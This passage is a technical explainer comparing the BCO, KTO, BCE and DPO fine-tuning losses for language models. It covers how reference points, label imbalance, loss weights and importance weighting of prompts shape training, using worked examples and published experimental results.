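The choice of loss curve determines how much each completion contributes to training. BCO keeps BCE's gradient but measures the reward from δ, so a good completion at a distance u from the reference point has a weight of σ(−u). In KTO, the gradient for such a completion is

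$$ -\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

KTO has an additional factor σ(u), which is small when the completion's reward is far below the reference point. With λ_D at 1, the weights are:

| Reward minus reference point, good completion | Weight in BCO | Weight in KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
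| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

For bad completions, the same weights apply with the signs in the first column reversed. The methods' weights barely differ on the correct side of the line. Further onto the wrong side, BCO's weight rises towards 1 while KTO's falls back towards zero, so a model trained with KTO learns little from good completions with a very low reward or bad completions with a very high one.

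Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in KTO giving little weight to examples whose rewards strongly conflict with their labels. People click the wrong button and disagree with one another, so if a reward strongly conflicts with a label after training on many other examples, the label may well be wrong. Suppose someone marks a poor answer as good by mistake, and training on correctly labelled examples of the same kind lowers its reward to 4 below the reference point. BCO then gives the answer 55 times as much weight as KTO does. However, KTO can't filter out errors from the start, because every reward is zero before training and correct and incorrect labels have the same weight.

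They warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard to learn because they are complex, and so underfit. To counter this, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all samples "equitably", meaning that no example is ignored because the model currently disagrees with it. As the table shows, BCO still weights examples unequally, because the model learns most from those it currently gets wrong.

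The level of the prompt is a third possible cause of a reward far from the reference point. In the two-prompt example, with z_ref at zero, KTO would give B's good completion a weight of 0.018 and its bad completion 0.002. Prompt B would then have almost no effect on training, although both of its labels are correct. BCE with the line at zero has the opposite problem, because it gives B's good completion a weight of 0.98, the highest in the dataset.

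Ethayarajh and colleagues tested changes to the curve and the reference point separately. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs. Standard KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and 52.6 on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Fixing z_ref at zero reduced the scores to 49.5 and 49.0. Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm, as in BCO, reduced them more, to 42.5 and 43.2. Scores on a knowledge test and a coding test hardly changed. On TydiQA, a question-answering test, the logarithmic version scored 36.6 and standard KTO scored 31.2.

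This is good evidence for the sigmoid with KTO's own reference point. It is weaker evidence about BCO, because the logarithmic version kept the clipped z_ref. A misplaced reference point does more harm with a logarithmic loss, which gives nearly full weight to every good completion far below that point. The logarithmic loss may therefore need a reference point like δ to work well.

### What Jung and colleagues measured

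Jung and colleagues tested the effect of δ by training a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with BCE and with BCO, which differ only in the reference point. The error term was smaller with BCO. This is guaranteed for a single pair, because δ is chosen to minimise that term, but not for a real dataset. The result therefore shows that a shared δ can be close enough to the individual midpoints to help.

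Jung and colleagues also recorded z_ref while training Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on Capybara, a smaller set of preference pairs. It fell to zero early in training, and from then on KTO differed from BCE only in the extra sigmoid factor. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this will happen if a developer first fine-tunes the model on the same completions that later serve as good examples, as Jung and colleagues did. Training also makes bad completions less probable after any prompt, including a mismatched one, which lowers the estimate of z_ref. In such cases, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z_ref to zero to save computation. Removing z_ref lowered the scores in their own test with Zephyr, because its earlier fine-tuning had used a different dataset.

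The KL divergence from the reference model followed the same grouping, with similar, relatively high values under BCO and DPO and similar, much lower values under KTO and BCE. BCE and BCO differ only in the reference point δ, so δ must account for the difference between them. Jung and colleagues suggest that the shift makes the trained model more like one trained with DPO. BCO's win rates were also higher than BCE's. However, a larger divergence is not better in itself, because the original objective penalises it. They also estimated the divergence from log-ratios, so the estimate depends on the same rough assumption about the data as their argument against clipping.

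The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, complicates the comparison between BCO and KTO. Jung and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, the usual value for DPO, for all methods in these experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO generally needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, because its rewards are smaller after z_ref is subtracted, and they recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶. A KTO model trained at a tenth of the recommended rate may stay close to the reference model for that reason alone. BCO users also need to check this setting. In Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* for version 1.12 of TRL, where BCO is still an experimental feature, the default is 5 × 10⁻⁷, but in an older version it was 100 times higher.

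The lengths of the trained models' answers, in tokens, partly fit the grouping:

| Model and training data | DPO | BCO | KTO | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 326 | 333 | 298 | 283 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Capybara | 387 | 417 | 323 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback | 325 | 337 | 317 | 310 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Capybara | 375 | 398 | 345 | 331 |

BCO's answers are the longest in every row of the table. On Capybara the two groups are clearly separate, but for Qwen on UltraFeedback, KTO is about as close to DPO as it is to BCE. The pattern does not hold when Jung and colleagues start from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, that model's answers averaged 775 tokens after KTO, 772 after DPO and 754 after BCO. In the table, answer length rose roughly in line with win rate, so some of BCO's advantage there may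 come from the judge favouring longer answers, despite instructions to disregard length.

Ma and colleagues, who developed neither BCO nor KTO, compared the two by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to write like a particular user. They labelled that user's past texts as good and an equal number of texts by other users as bad. BCO scored higher than KTO on all ten measures of overlap with what the user had actually written, by 0.002 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. KTO might have been expected to do better, because it tolerates doubtful labels and many of the "bad" texts were competent. The margins are small, and both methods usually scored below ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts. BCO and KTO differ in both the loss curve and the reference point, so the scores can't show which of the two gave BCO its lead.

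## How sampling changes what is learned, and the share of good labels

Suppose a recipe service has collected 1,000 thumbs-up and 4,000 thumbs-down, and then deletes half of the thumbs-down at random to save space. A classifier trained on the remaining data will give every answer a higher score, even though the answers are no better, because the share of good labels has risen from 20% to 33%. In BCO the classifier is the language model itself, so deleting the labels can change what the model writes. The scores also depend on which prompts were labelled and where the completions came from.

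### What an unrestricted classifier learns

Bayes' rule separates these influences for a classifier that can give each completion any score. This result comes from algebra on the BCE loss, not from experiments, and it describes a language model only approximately.

Let n⁺ and n⁻ be the numbers of good and bad examples. Write p⁺(x) for the share of the good examples that have the prompt x, and p⁺(y|x) for the share of those that have the completion y. Among the bad examples, the same shares are p⁻(x) and p⁻(y|x). The dataset then contains n⁺p⁺(x)p⁺(y|x) good labels on completion y of prompt x, and n⁻p⁻(x)p⁻(y|x) bad ones. If the classifier's score is s, these examples add

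$$-\,n^+p^+(x)\,p^+(y|x)\,\log\sigma(s)\;-\;n^-p^-(x)\,p^-(y|x)\,\log\sigma(-s)$$

to the total loss. The sum is lowest when σ(s) equals the fraction of these labels that are good. The best score is therefore the log of the ratio of good labels to bad ones:

$$s^*(x,y)=\underbrace{\log\frac{n^+}{n^-}}_{\text{label share}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}}_{\text{prompt mix}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p^+(y|x)}{p^-(y|x)}}_{\text{completion}}$$

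In plain BCE the score is the implicit reward, and in BCO it is the implicit reward minus δ.

Suppose that, at the recipe service, answers to the question about the soft-boiled egg received 50 of the thumbs-up (5%) and 80 of the thumbs-down (2%). Each time, the model gave the precise answer A, the vague answer B, or answer C, "Six or seven minutes." Users gave A 30 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, so its best score is log(30/8) = 1.32. This score is the sum of three terms. The label share contributes log(1,000/4,000) = −1.39, and the prompt mix contributes log(5/2) = 0.92. The completion term is log 6 = 1.79, because A makes up 60% of the good answers to the question and 10% of the bad ones.

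| Answer | Good labels | Bad labels | Full score | Score without label share | Completion term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 8 | 1.32 | 2.71 | 1.79 |
| C | 10 | 12 | −0.18 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| B | 10 | 60 | −1.79 | −0.41 | −1.32 |

The answers rank the same in every column, because the label share and the prompt mix are the same for all completions of one prompt. But C's score changes sign. Slightly more users disliked C than liked it, so its full score is negative. Yet 45% of its labels are good, compared with 20% across the whole service, which puts it well above average for this dataset.

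With plain BCE, C would therefore end up less probable than under the reference model, and some of the lost probability would go to unlabelled answers.

When preference pairs are split into binary labels, each prompt contributes one good and one bad example, so the label-share and prompt-mix terms are both zero. The remaining completion term reflects every systematic difference between the good and bad completions of a prompt, including which model wrote them. BCE relies on this balance to remove the prompt-only terms, whereas DPO cancels them by itself.

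A language model's scores can't vary as freely as the derivation assumes, because its probabilities for each prompt must sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. The first makes up 60% of the good completions and 40% of the bad ones, and the second the reverse, so the best scores are 0.41 and −0.41. To reach 0.41 with β at 0.1 and no reference point, the first answer would have to become 58 times as probable, but a probability of 0.5 can at most double.

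With a reference point, the model could still produce both scores. Probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.0003 give implicit rewards of 0.07 and −0.74, and a δ of −0.34 shifts these to 0.41 and −0.41. But BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset, and another prompt would usually need a different value. The three-term formula therefore gives the scores the loss favours, and a real model can only approximate them.

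### Averaging by class or over all examples

The label share is the easiest of the three terms to remove because it is the same for every example. The BCO loss averages good and bad examples separately, which gives each good example a weight of 1/n⁺ and each bad one a weight of 1/n⁻, so the score does not depend on n⁺ or n⁻. For the recipe service, this has the same effect as counting each thumbs-up four times. If a program averages the loss over all the examples in a batch instead, the score depends on the label share again.

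Removing a shift in the implicit reward that is the same for every completion loses nothing useful, because the shift carries no information about which answer to write. Leaving it in can do harm. With β at 0.1, a shift of −1.39 makes a completion 4¹⁰, or about a million, times less probable. The model can't lower the probability of everything it might write by this much, but it can do so for most of the labelled completions, because they are a tiny fraction of all possible text.

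An ordinary classifier would account for the share of good labels in its intercept, without changing the rest of the score. BCO's δ can't do this, because it is computed from the rewards. If every reward falls by 1.39, δ falls by 1.39 too, and the scores stay the same. When the loss pools all examples and training treats δ as a constant at each step, a majority of bad labels can keep pushing the rewards down without bringing the scores closer to their targets.

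Averaging by class can fail when batches are small, because a batch may contain no examples of one class. Hugging Face's BCO trainer defaults to eight examples per device. If 10% of the labels are good, 43% of random batches of eight contain no good examples, so the average over good examples is undefined. A developer can avoid this by giving each class a fixed weight, calculated once from the whole dataset, or by repeating examples of the rarer class until the two are equally common.

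Giving a rare class a larger weight has the same effect on the average gradient as repeating its completions, but it produces occasional large gradients and many small ones. Repetition spreads the influence of the class more evenly over the batches, but the model trains on the same few completions repeatedly, which makes it more likely to memorise them.

### A reference point that follows the majority

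The share of good labels can also affect what is learned through δ. Suppose good completions have an average reward of 1, bad ones have an average of −3, and 10% of the labels are good. The midpoint of the two averages is −1, whatever the label share. The pooled average over all examples is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6, which is close to the bad completions' average. In general, the pooled average minus the midpoint is (g − ½)(a − b), where g is the share of good labels and a and b are the average rewards of good and bad completions.

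For a good completion with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of −3, the choice of δ gives these weights in the gradient:

| Reference point | Weight, good example | Weight, bad example | Total weight of bad relative to good, classes averaged separately | Same, all examples pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (midpoint) | 0.119 | 0.119 | 1 | 9 |
| −2.6 (pooled average) | 0.027 | 0.401 | 15 | 136 |

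With the pooled average, the good completion is so far above the line that it barely influences training, while the bad one is just below the line and still has a large influence. Averaging the loss by class doesn't correct this. The last column shows the result of pooling both the rewards and the loss.

A fitted intercept would move the other way. The δ that minimises the pooled loss for these rewards is about 0.3, well above the midpoint, and would class most completions as bad. At that δ, the two classes would have equal total influence. The pooled average instead moves the line down, which adds to the effect of having more bad labels.

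The line also keeps moving as training continues. With 10% good labels, a typical bad completion is below the pooled average by only a tenth of the gap between the two class averages. Its score reaches −2, where its loss is 0.127, only when the gap reaches 20. If the line is instead the midpoint between the class averages, a gap of 4 is enough. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 20 means that the log-probabilities of typical good and bad completions have moved apart by 200, compared with 40 for the midpoint. With 90% good labels, a typical good completion is only a tenth of the gap above the pooled average, so training keeps pushing up the implicit rewards of good completions, which have a fixed maximum.

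Ma and colleagues attribute this drift to standard BCO, which they describe as averaging good and bad rewards together within each batch. But the formula they give for BCO uses the published midpoint, which doesn't drift with the label share.

Their account fits Hugging Face's older documentation better, although the documentation's brief wording may just be a loose description of the midpoint. The version 1.12 documentation doesn't define δ. A developer with unequal numbers of good and bad labels would need to check the installed version's code or balance the data first.

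Ma and colleagues instead keep a separate moving average for each class, which amounts to the published formula with the smoothing applied to each class. Even if a batch has very few good examples, the running value for that class still holds information from earlier batches.

They tested the separate averages on C-BPO, their own variant of BCO, which corrects the loss for texts by other users that the target user might also have written. C-BPO averages its loss separately over the target user's texts and other users' texts, so changing their ratio should affect training mainly through δ. The test covered the 40 users with the longest histories and used different portions of each history, with either 0.5 or 1.5 texts by others for each text by the target user.

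C-BPO did noticeably worse without the separate averages as the ratio moved away from 1. With a ratio of 1.5 and a short history, it performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts. The separate averages made it much less sensitive to the ratio. When the history was long enough, C-BPO also worked well enough without them.

Even with separate averages, extra bad examples didn't always help. When training used less than about half of the user's history, a ratio of 1.5 gave worse results than a ratio of 1, and it gave better results only with more data. A shortage of good examples can therefore still do harm after δ is corrected. Ma and colleagues suggest that the method needs enough of the target user's texts before it can learn from the differences between users.

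The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the classes. They describe the standard method as calculating δ from a single batch, whereas their own method also smooths it over many batches. Some of the improvement may come from the smoothing, which Jung and colleagues had already included in BCO. The ratios were also mild. If good examples had an average reward of 1 and bad examples −3, the pooled δ would be −0.3 at a ratio of 0.5 and −1.4 at a ratio of 1.5, compared with a midpoint of −1. The full datasets listed by Ma and colleagues have roughly 25 to 80 times as many entries from other users as from an average target user. At 80 to 1, the pooled δ would be −2.95, almost the same as the bad examples' average.

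### KTO's loss weights

KTO handles uneven labels with its weights λ_D for good examples and λ_U for bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac32$$

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They found the range by experiment. It makes the total weight of the good examples equal to or somewhat greater than that of the bad ones, presumably because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that giving the bad examples more total weight may work better.

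The weights have a more drastic effect in KTO than in BCE. In KTO's gradient, good and bad labels on the same completion have the same sigmoid factors, so only the weighted counts determine whether the completion's reward rises or falls. It rises if λ_D times the number of good labels exceeds λ_U times the number of bad ones, and falls otherwise. With an unrestricted classifier, the reward would keep moving in that direction, ever more slowly, whereas the BCE score would settle at the log of a ratio.

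In the egg example, equal weights raise only the probability of A. For the recipe service, the recommended λ_D is 4 to 6. At 4, C has a weighted count of 40 good to 12 bad, so its probability rises too, while B's still falls because its count is 40 good to 60 bad. At 6, B's weighted counts are equal, so training does not push its probability either way. The weights therefore determine how much better than average a completion has to be before training makes it more probable.

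The share of good labels also affects KTO's reference point z_ref. When most completions are bad, the estimate is more likely to be negative, and KTO then clips it to zero. A bad majority would pull a pooled δ down, but the clipping at least stops z_ref from falling below zero.

To test KTO on uneven data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into equal numbers of good and bad examples, then randomly discarded a growing share of the good ones before training Llama-7B. With 90% removed, one good example remained for every ten bad ones, and they set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. The KTO model still did better than a DPO model trained on all the pairs, although it was trained on only 55% as many completions and most of its bad examples no longer had a good counterpart.

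This is a strong result for data with few good labels, but it doesn't show what happens when bad ones are scarce, because the experiments discarded only good examples. The experiments also adjusted the weights each time, so it's unclear how much worse KTO would have been without the adjustment. KTO may also have had room to lose some quality, since it was already significantly better than DPO on Llama-7B when neither method followed supervised fine-tuning.

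Randomly discarding examples changes the share of good labels but, apart from chance variation, not the mix of prompts or the source of the completions. The test therefore varied only the log(n⁺/n⁻) term in the derivation. Labels from a live service could be uneven because the model fails on certain kinds of question, and reweighting good and bad examples would then correct only part of the problem.

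Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D on balanced data, with Zephyr-β-SFT trained on UltraFeedback and λ_U fixed at 1:

| λ_D | GSM8K (maths) | BigBench-Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights gave the best score on both tests. Setting λ_D to 1.33, which the recommended range would allow here, lowered the BigBench-Hard score by 7 points, compared with 2 points at 0.75, which is outside the range. Coding scores varied by 2.5 points without a clear pattern. The results support keeping the classes roughly balanced and avoiding a λ_D as low as 0.5. They give little support for favouring good examples by a third or more, so a ratio near 1 seems the safer starting point.

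### How a cut-off sets the label share

When the original feedback is a score, the developer chooses the label share by choosing the cut-off between good and bad. Imagine 100 completions rated from 1 to 5, with 5 ratings of 1, 10 of 2, 20 of 3, 40 of 4 and 25 of 5. The four possible cut-offs produce very different datasets:

| Ratings counted as good | Good | Bad | log(n⁺/n⁻) | Weight on each good example that balances the classes |
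|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 95 | 5 | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| 3 to 5 | 85 | 15 | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| 4 and 5 | 65 | 35 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 5 only | 25 | 75 | −1.10 | 3.00 |

Raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 lowers the label-share term by 1.72 for every completion, even those whose labels stay the same. The weights in the last column cancel this term, but the 40 completions rated 4 still change from good to bad. Training on the new labels will tend to make answers of that quality less probable, which makes sense only if the model can be expected to write better ones.

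The best cut-off therefore depends on the model as well as on the raters. If a model's completions are already mostly rated 4, labelling 4s as good does little to help it improve. If they are mostly rated 2, a cut-off at 5 leaves very few good examples and gives a 4 the same label as a 1. The cut-off doesn't have to produce equal classes, since weighting or repeating examples can balance them afterwards.

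Any single cut-off discards the distance between ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave loss functions designed for scores to future work, but suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores. One way to do this is to place the cut-off at 3.5 and weight each completion by its distance from it, so that a 5 has a weight of 1.5 and a 4 a weight of 0.5. In the example, the total weight is 57.5 for the good completions and 37.5 for the bad ones, so the good share falls from 65% to 61%. Any further balancing should use these totals instead of the number of examples in each class.

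Jung and colleagues compared BCO with DPO and KTO on HelpSteer2, a dataset of completions rated on a five-point scale. To turn the ratings into binary labels, they counted a helpfulness score of 4 as good and scores of 3 or below as bad. This gave them 14,442 labelled completions, of which 38.65% (about 5,580) were good.

The choice of prompts had already limited the share of good labels. HelpSteer2 has two completions for each prompt, and to make the comparison with DPO fair, the experiment used only the 7,221 prompts whose completions had different scores. At most one completion per prompt could then score 4, so at most half of the labels could be good. The filter also excluded prompts where both completions scored 4, although a binary method could have used them.

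Each good completion therefore also has a bad counterpart for the same prompt, which is the case for about 5,580 prompts. The other 1,640 or so have two bad completions, one better than the other. DPO could learn from that difference, but BCO and KTO received two bad labels. A lower cut-off would have labelled some of these better completions good, but also some completions that had lost to one scored 4.

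### Balancing HelpSteer2

For BCO, Jung and colleagues balanced the data by oversampling, which means repeating good completions. Making the two classes equal takes about 3,280 repeats, so each good completion appears 1.59 times on average and each bad one appears once. They trained for seven epochs, or passes through the data. If each epoch covered the enlarged dataset, the model trained on each good completion about 11 times on average.

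They explain that without oversampling, the term for good examples would be smaller in scale than the term for bad ones, which could make training unstable. This is puzzling if the program follows their formula, which averages each class separately, so the number of examples in a class has no effect on its average. The explanation makes sense if the program averages the loss over all the examples in a batch, as many training programs do. In that case, oversampling makes the program agree with the formula. Oversampling also makes the pooled average of the rewards equal to the midpoint, so either definition of δ would give roughly the same result.

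For KTO, they instead changed λ_U, the loss weight on *bad* examples. The paper gives it as 1.58, roughly the ratio of bad to good completions. But bad completions were already in the majority, so this would increase the imbalance, making their total weight 2.5 times that of the good completions. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the ratio of good to bad total weight be at least 1, and here it would be 0.40. To follow their rule with λ_U at 1, λ_D, the weight on good examples, would have needed to be between 1.59 and 2.38.

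The number may be a notation error. Jung and colleagues say they changed the weight to address the imbalance, and a λ_D of 1.58 would have corrected it almost exactly. If they did apply 1.58 to the bad examples, KTO was at a disadvantage in their HelpSteer2 experiments. In the UltraFeedback test with different values of λ_D, a ratio of 0.5 lowered the BigBench-Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. Win rates on HelpSteer2 might respond differently, but BCO's lead over KTO there is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with the weight on the good examples.

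Jung and colleagues balanced HelpSteer2 by oversampling. Their other two datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, consist of preference pairs, which give equal numbers of good and bad labels when split. Their results therefore don't show how BCO behaves with uneven labels. BCO's formula should make it insensitive to the share of good labels, but this hasn't been tested directly, as it has for KTO.

A developer who uses BCO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data will probably have to balance the labels before training. Several of the settings that Hugging Face lists as specific to its BCO trainer control how bad examples are reweighted by prompt, but none sets separate weights for good and bad labels. Oversampling the rarer label is a simple substitute when the labels are only moderately uneven. But it can't supply good labels for prompts that have none, and almost a quarter of the prompts in HelpSteer2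 have only bad ones.

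## When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Having equal numbers of good and bad labels doesn't mean that the labels come from similar prompts. In the 2024 preprint of the BCO paper, Jung and colleagues imagine a deployed model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Its users mostly give thumbs-up to its writing and thumbs-down to its code. Suppose the service collects 1,000 labels of each kind:

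| Prompt | Good labels | Bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 |
| Coding | 200 | 800 |

A classifier can do fairly well on this data without learning anything about quality. If it gives every writing completion a 0.8 probability of being good and every coding completion a 0.2 probability, the BCE loss falls from 1.386 to 1.001. The prompt-mix term of the ideal score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for writing and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for coding.

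Suppose coding answers with a worked test are twice as common among the good coding completions as among the bad ones. Their score should be log 2, or 0.69, but the prompt mix lowers it to −0.69. With the dividing line at zero, training would make these answers less probable, even though users prefer them to the model's other code. Likewise, a kind of writing that is twice as common among the bad writing completions as among the good ones would score 0.69 instead of −0.69, and training would make it more probable.

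BCE is an upper bound on the DPO loss when the good and bad completions have the same distribution of prompts. This data also breaks that condition.

### Reweighting the bad completions

Jung and colleagues proposed distribution matching to restore this condition. The good examples keep their weight of 1, and each bad example gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}$$

where p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) are again the shares of the good and the bad examples that have prompt x. The BCO loss becomes

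$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^+}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^-}\big[w(x)\,\log\sigma(-(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta))\big]$$

This is importance weighting, which makes an average over one distribution equal to an average over another. A prompt appears among the bad examples with frequency p⁻(x), and multiplying by p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) replaces that frequency with p⁺(x). The second term is then the average loss on bad completions whose prompts are distributed like those of the good ones. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as well established in ordinary supervised learning, where it adapts a classifier to data distributed differently from its training set.

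In the example, a bad writing completion gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a bad coding completion gets 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The 200 bad writing completions then have a total weight of 800 and the 800 bad coding completions have a total weight of 200. This matches the good completions, so the topic no longer helps the classifier. The score for coding answers with a worked test returns to 0.69.

The weights make the training signal noisier, because a few examples now count for a lot. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be about as precise:

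$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(800+200)^2}{200\times 4^2+800\times(1/4)^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250}\approx 308$$

The 1,000 bad examples therefore carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. The bad completions for writing prompts account for 3,200 of the 3,250 in the denominator, so almost all the noise comes from them. A mistake in one of those 200 labels does as much damage as 16 mistaken coding labels.

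After matching, the average bad reward used to calculate the reference point δ should also be weighted. Suppose that the average rewards are 1 for good writing, −1 for bad writing, −3 for good code and −5 for bad code. The good completions then average 0.2. The bad ones average −4.2 without weights and −1.8 with them, so δ, the midpoint between the good and bad averages, is −2.0 without weights and −0.8 with them. A typical bad piece of writing is above the unweighted δ, and so counts as good, but is just below the weighted one. Good code is below δ in both cases because the two topics share one δ.

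### Estimating the weights

Real prompts don't arrive in two labelled groups, and most of them occur only once. The developer can't count how often each prompt appears among the good and the bad examples, and has to estimate the ratio from similar prompts. Jung and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts about similar things get similar lists. They used nomic-embed-text-v1.5, an openly available model.
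2. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, learns to predict from these numbers whether a prompt comes from the good or the bad set. It never sees the completions.

Let q(x) be the probability this classifier gives to the good set. If the classifier is accurate, Bayes' rule gives the odds

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}=\frac{n^+\,p^+(x)}{n^-\,p^-(x)}$$

When the two sets are the same size, as Jung and colleagues assume in their derivation, n⁺ and n⁻ cancel and the weight equals the odds. A prompt with a q of 0.8 gets a weight of 4. If the sizes differ, the developer has to multiply the odds by n⁻/n⁺ or train the classifier on equal numbers of prompts from each set.

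Suppose the service has 1,000 good labels and 4,000 bad ones in the same proportions, so 800 of the bad labels are for writing and 3,200 for coding. The odds are now 800/800 = 1 for a writing prompt and 200/3,200 = 1/16 for a coding prompt, a quarter of the correct weights. What this does depends on how the program averages the loss:

| Loss | Uncorrected odds as weights | Odds multiplied by n⁻/n⁺ |
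|---|---|---|
| Good and bad averaged separately, as in BCO's formula | Bad examples have only a quarter of their proper influence | Prompts and labels both balanced |
| All examples pooled | Prompts and labels both balanced | Prompts balanced, but bad examples have four times the influence of good ones |

When good and bad examples are pooled, weighting the bad ones by the uncorrected odds both matches the prompts and corrects for the label share, because their total weight is 800 × 1 + 3,200 × 1/16 = 1,000, the number of good examples. If the two groups are averaged separately, the same odds would correct for the label share twice. This would raise every score by log 4, or 1.39, as much as the shift that matching was meant to remove.

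The estimate is also sensitive to small errors when the classifier is confident, because raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the weight from 19 to 99. Overfitting makes such values likely. An embedding from nomic-embed-text-v1.5 normally has 768 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to nearly always separate 1,000 or so prompts perfectly, even if they were split into the two sets at random. Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. A developer can also test the classifier on prompts it wasn't trained on. If it does no better than chance, the embedding shows no difference between the two sets of prompts, and any weights far from 1 are noise.

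### What matching takes for granted

The weight depends only on the prompt, so distribution matching can correct only for differences in prompts. It assumes that, for any given prompt, the completions labelled bad are like those that would have been rejected in preference pairs. This assumption fails if, for instance, the good and bad completions came from different models, or if the kind of mistake users see affects whether they click.

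Prompts themselves can also differ in ways that the embedding doesn't capture. Suppose that the coding prompts in the example were either easy or hard, and that the embedding represents their topic but not their difficulty. Every bad coding completion then gets the same weight of 1/4:

| Coding prompts | Good labels | Bad labels | Bad labels after weighting by topic | Weight that would match difficulty too |
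|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 100 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 700 | 175 | 0.07 |

The good and bad coding completions now each have a total weight of 200, but hard prompts still have 3.5 times as much weight among the bad completions as among the good ones. This lowers the score of every labelled answer to a hard coding question by 1.25. Scores for easy coding questions are raised by a larger amount, because their good labels outweigh their bad ones six to one. Before weighting, the shifts were −2.64 for the hard questions and 0.41 for the easy ones. Matching by topic raised both by 1.39, which reduced the error for hard questions and increased it for easy ones.

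Prompt difficulty is likely to cause trouble in practice because models fail more often on harder prompts. Difficulty is also harder to judge from a prompt than topic is, since two requests to fix a program can look alike even when one needs a missing bracket and the other needs a new algorithm.

Kumagai and colleagues discuss the general form of this problem. Methods that adapt a classifier using only unlabelled data from the new distribution have to assume a type of shift, such as a change in the inputs alone, and that type is usually difficult or impossible to identify from the unlabelled data. The method Kumagai and colleagues propose avoids the assumption by using a small amount of weakly labelled data from the new distribution to estimate weights for inputs and labels jointly. They study general classification, not language models. A service could apply the idea by drawing a few hundred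 prompts at random from its traffic and paying annotators to judge the answers. Those labels would show how much the weighted clicks still differ from the data it wants.

Matching also needs overlap, meaning that each kind of prompt must have both good and bad labels. If users never give a thumbs-down to poems, the data contains no poems labelled bad, and reweighting can't add any. If coding prompts have bad labels but no good ones, p⁺(x) is zero, so the weight is zero and those examples drop out of training.

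### Less weight where the model fails

A drawback of distribution matching in this example is that it cuts the weight of the 800 bad coding completions by three quarters, although they are the clearest evidence of what is wrong with the model. Coding made up half of all labels before matching, but afterwards it makes up a fifth of the weight on both the good and the bad side. The other four fifths goes to writing, which the model already does well.

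There is some case for the reduction, because the probability that bad code loses may go to other text that is no better. The 200 good coding completions help direct that probability to better text, so training on 800 bad ones without enough good ones to compare them with could do more harm than good. But this is a reason to balance good and bad code, which can be done without giving coding so little of the total weight.

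The theorem requires the two sets of prompts to match each other. It doesn't require them to match the *good* set. A developer could pick any target distribution t(x) that both sets cover, and weight the good examples by t(x)/p⁺(x) and the bad ones by t(x)/p⁻(x). Distribution matching as Jung and colleagues define it sets t to p⁺. Setting it to p⁻ reverses the ratio and applies it to the good examples instead, and a third choice is to give both topics half of the weight:

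| Target mix of prompts | Weight, good writing | Weight, good code | Weight, bad writing | Weight, bad code | Effective good examples | Effective bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the good set, 20% coding | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 308 |
| As in the bad set, 80% coding | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 308 | 1,000 |
| Half writing, half coding | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 640 | 640 |

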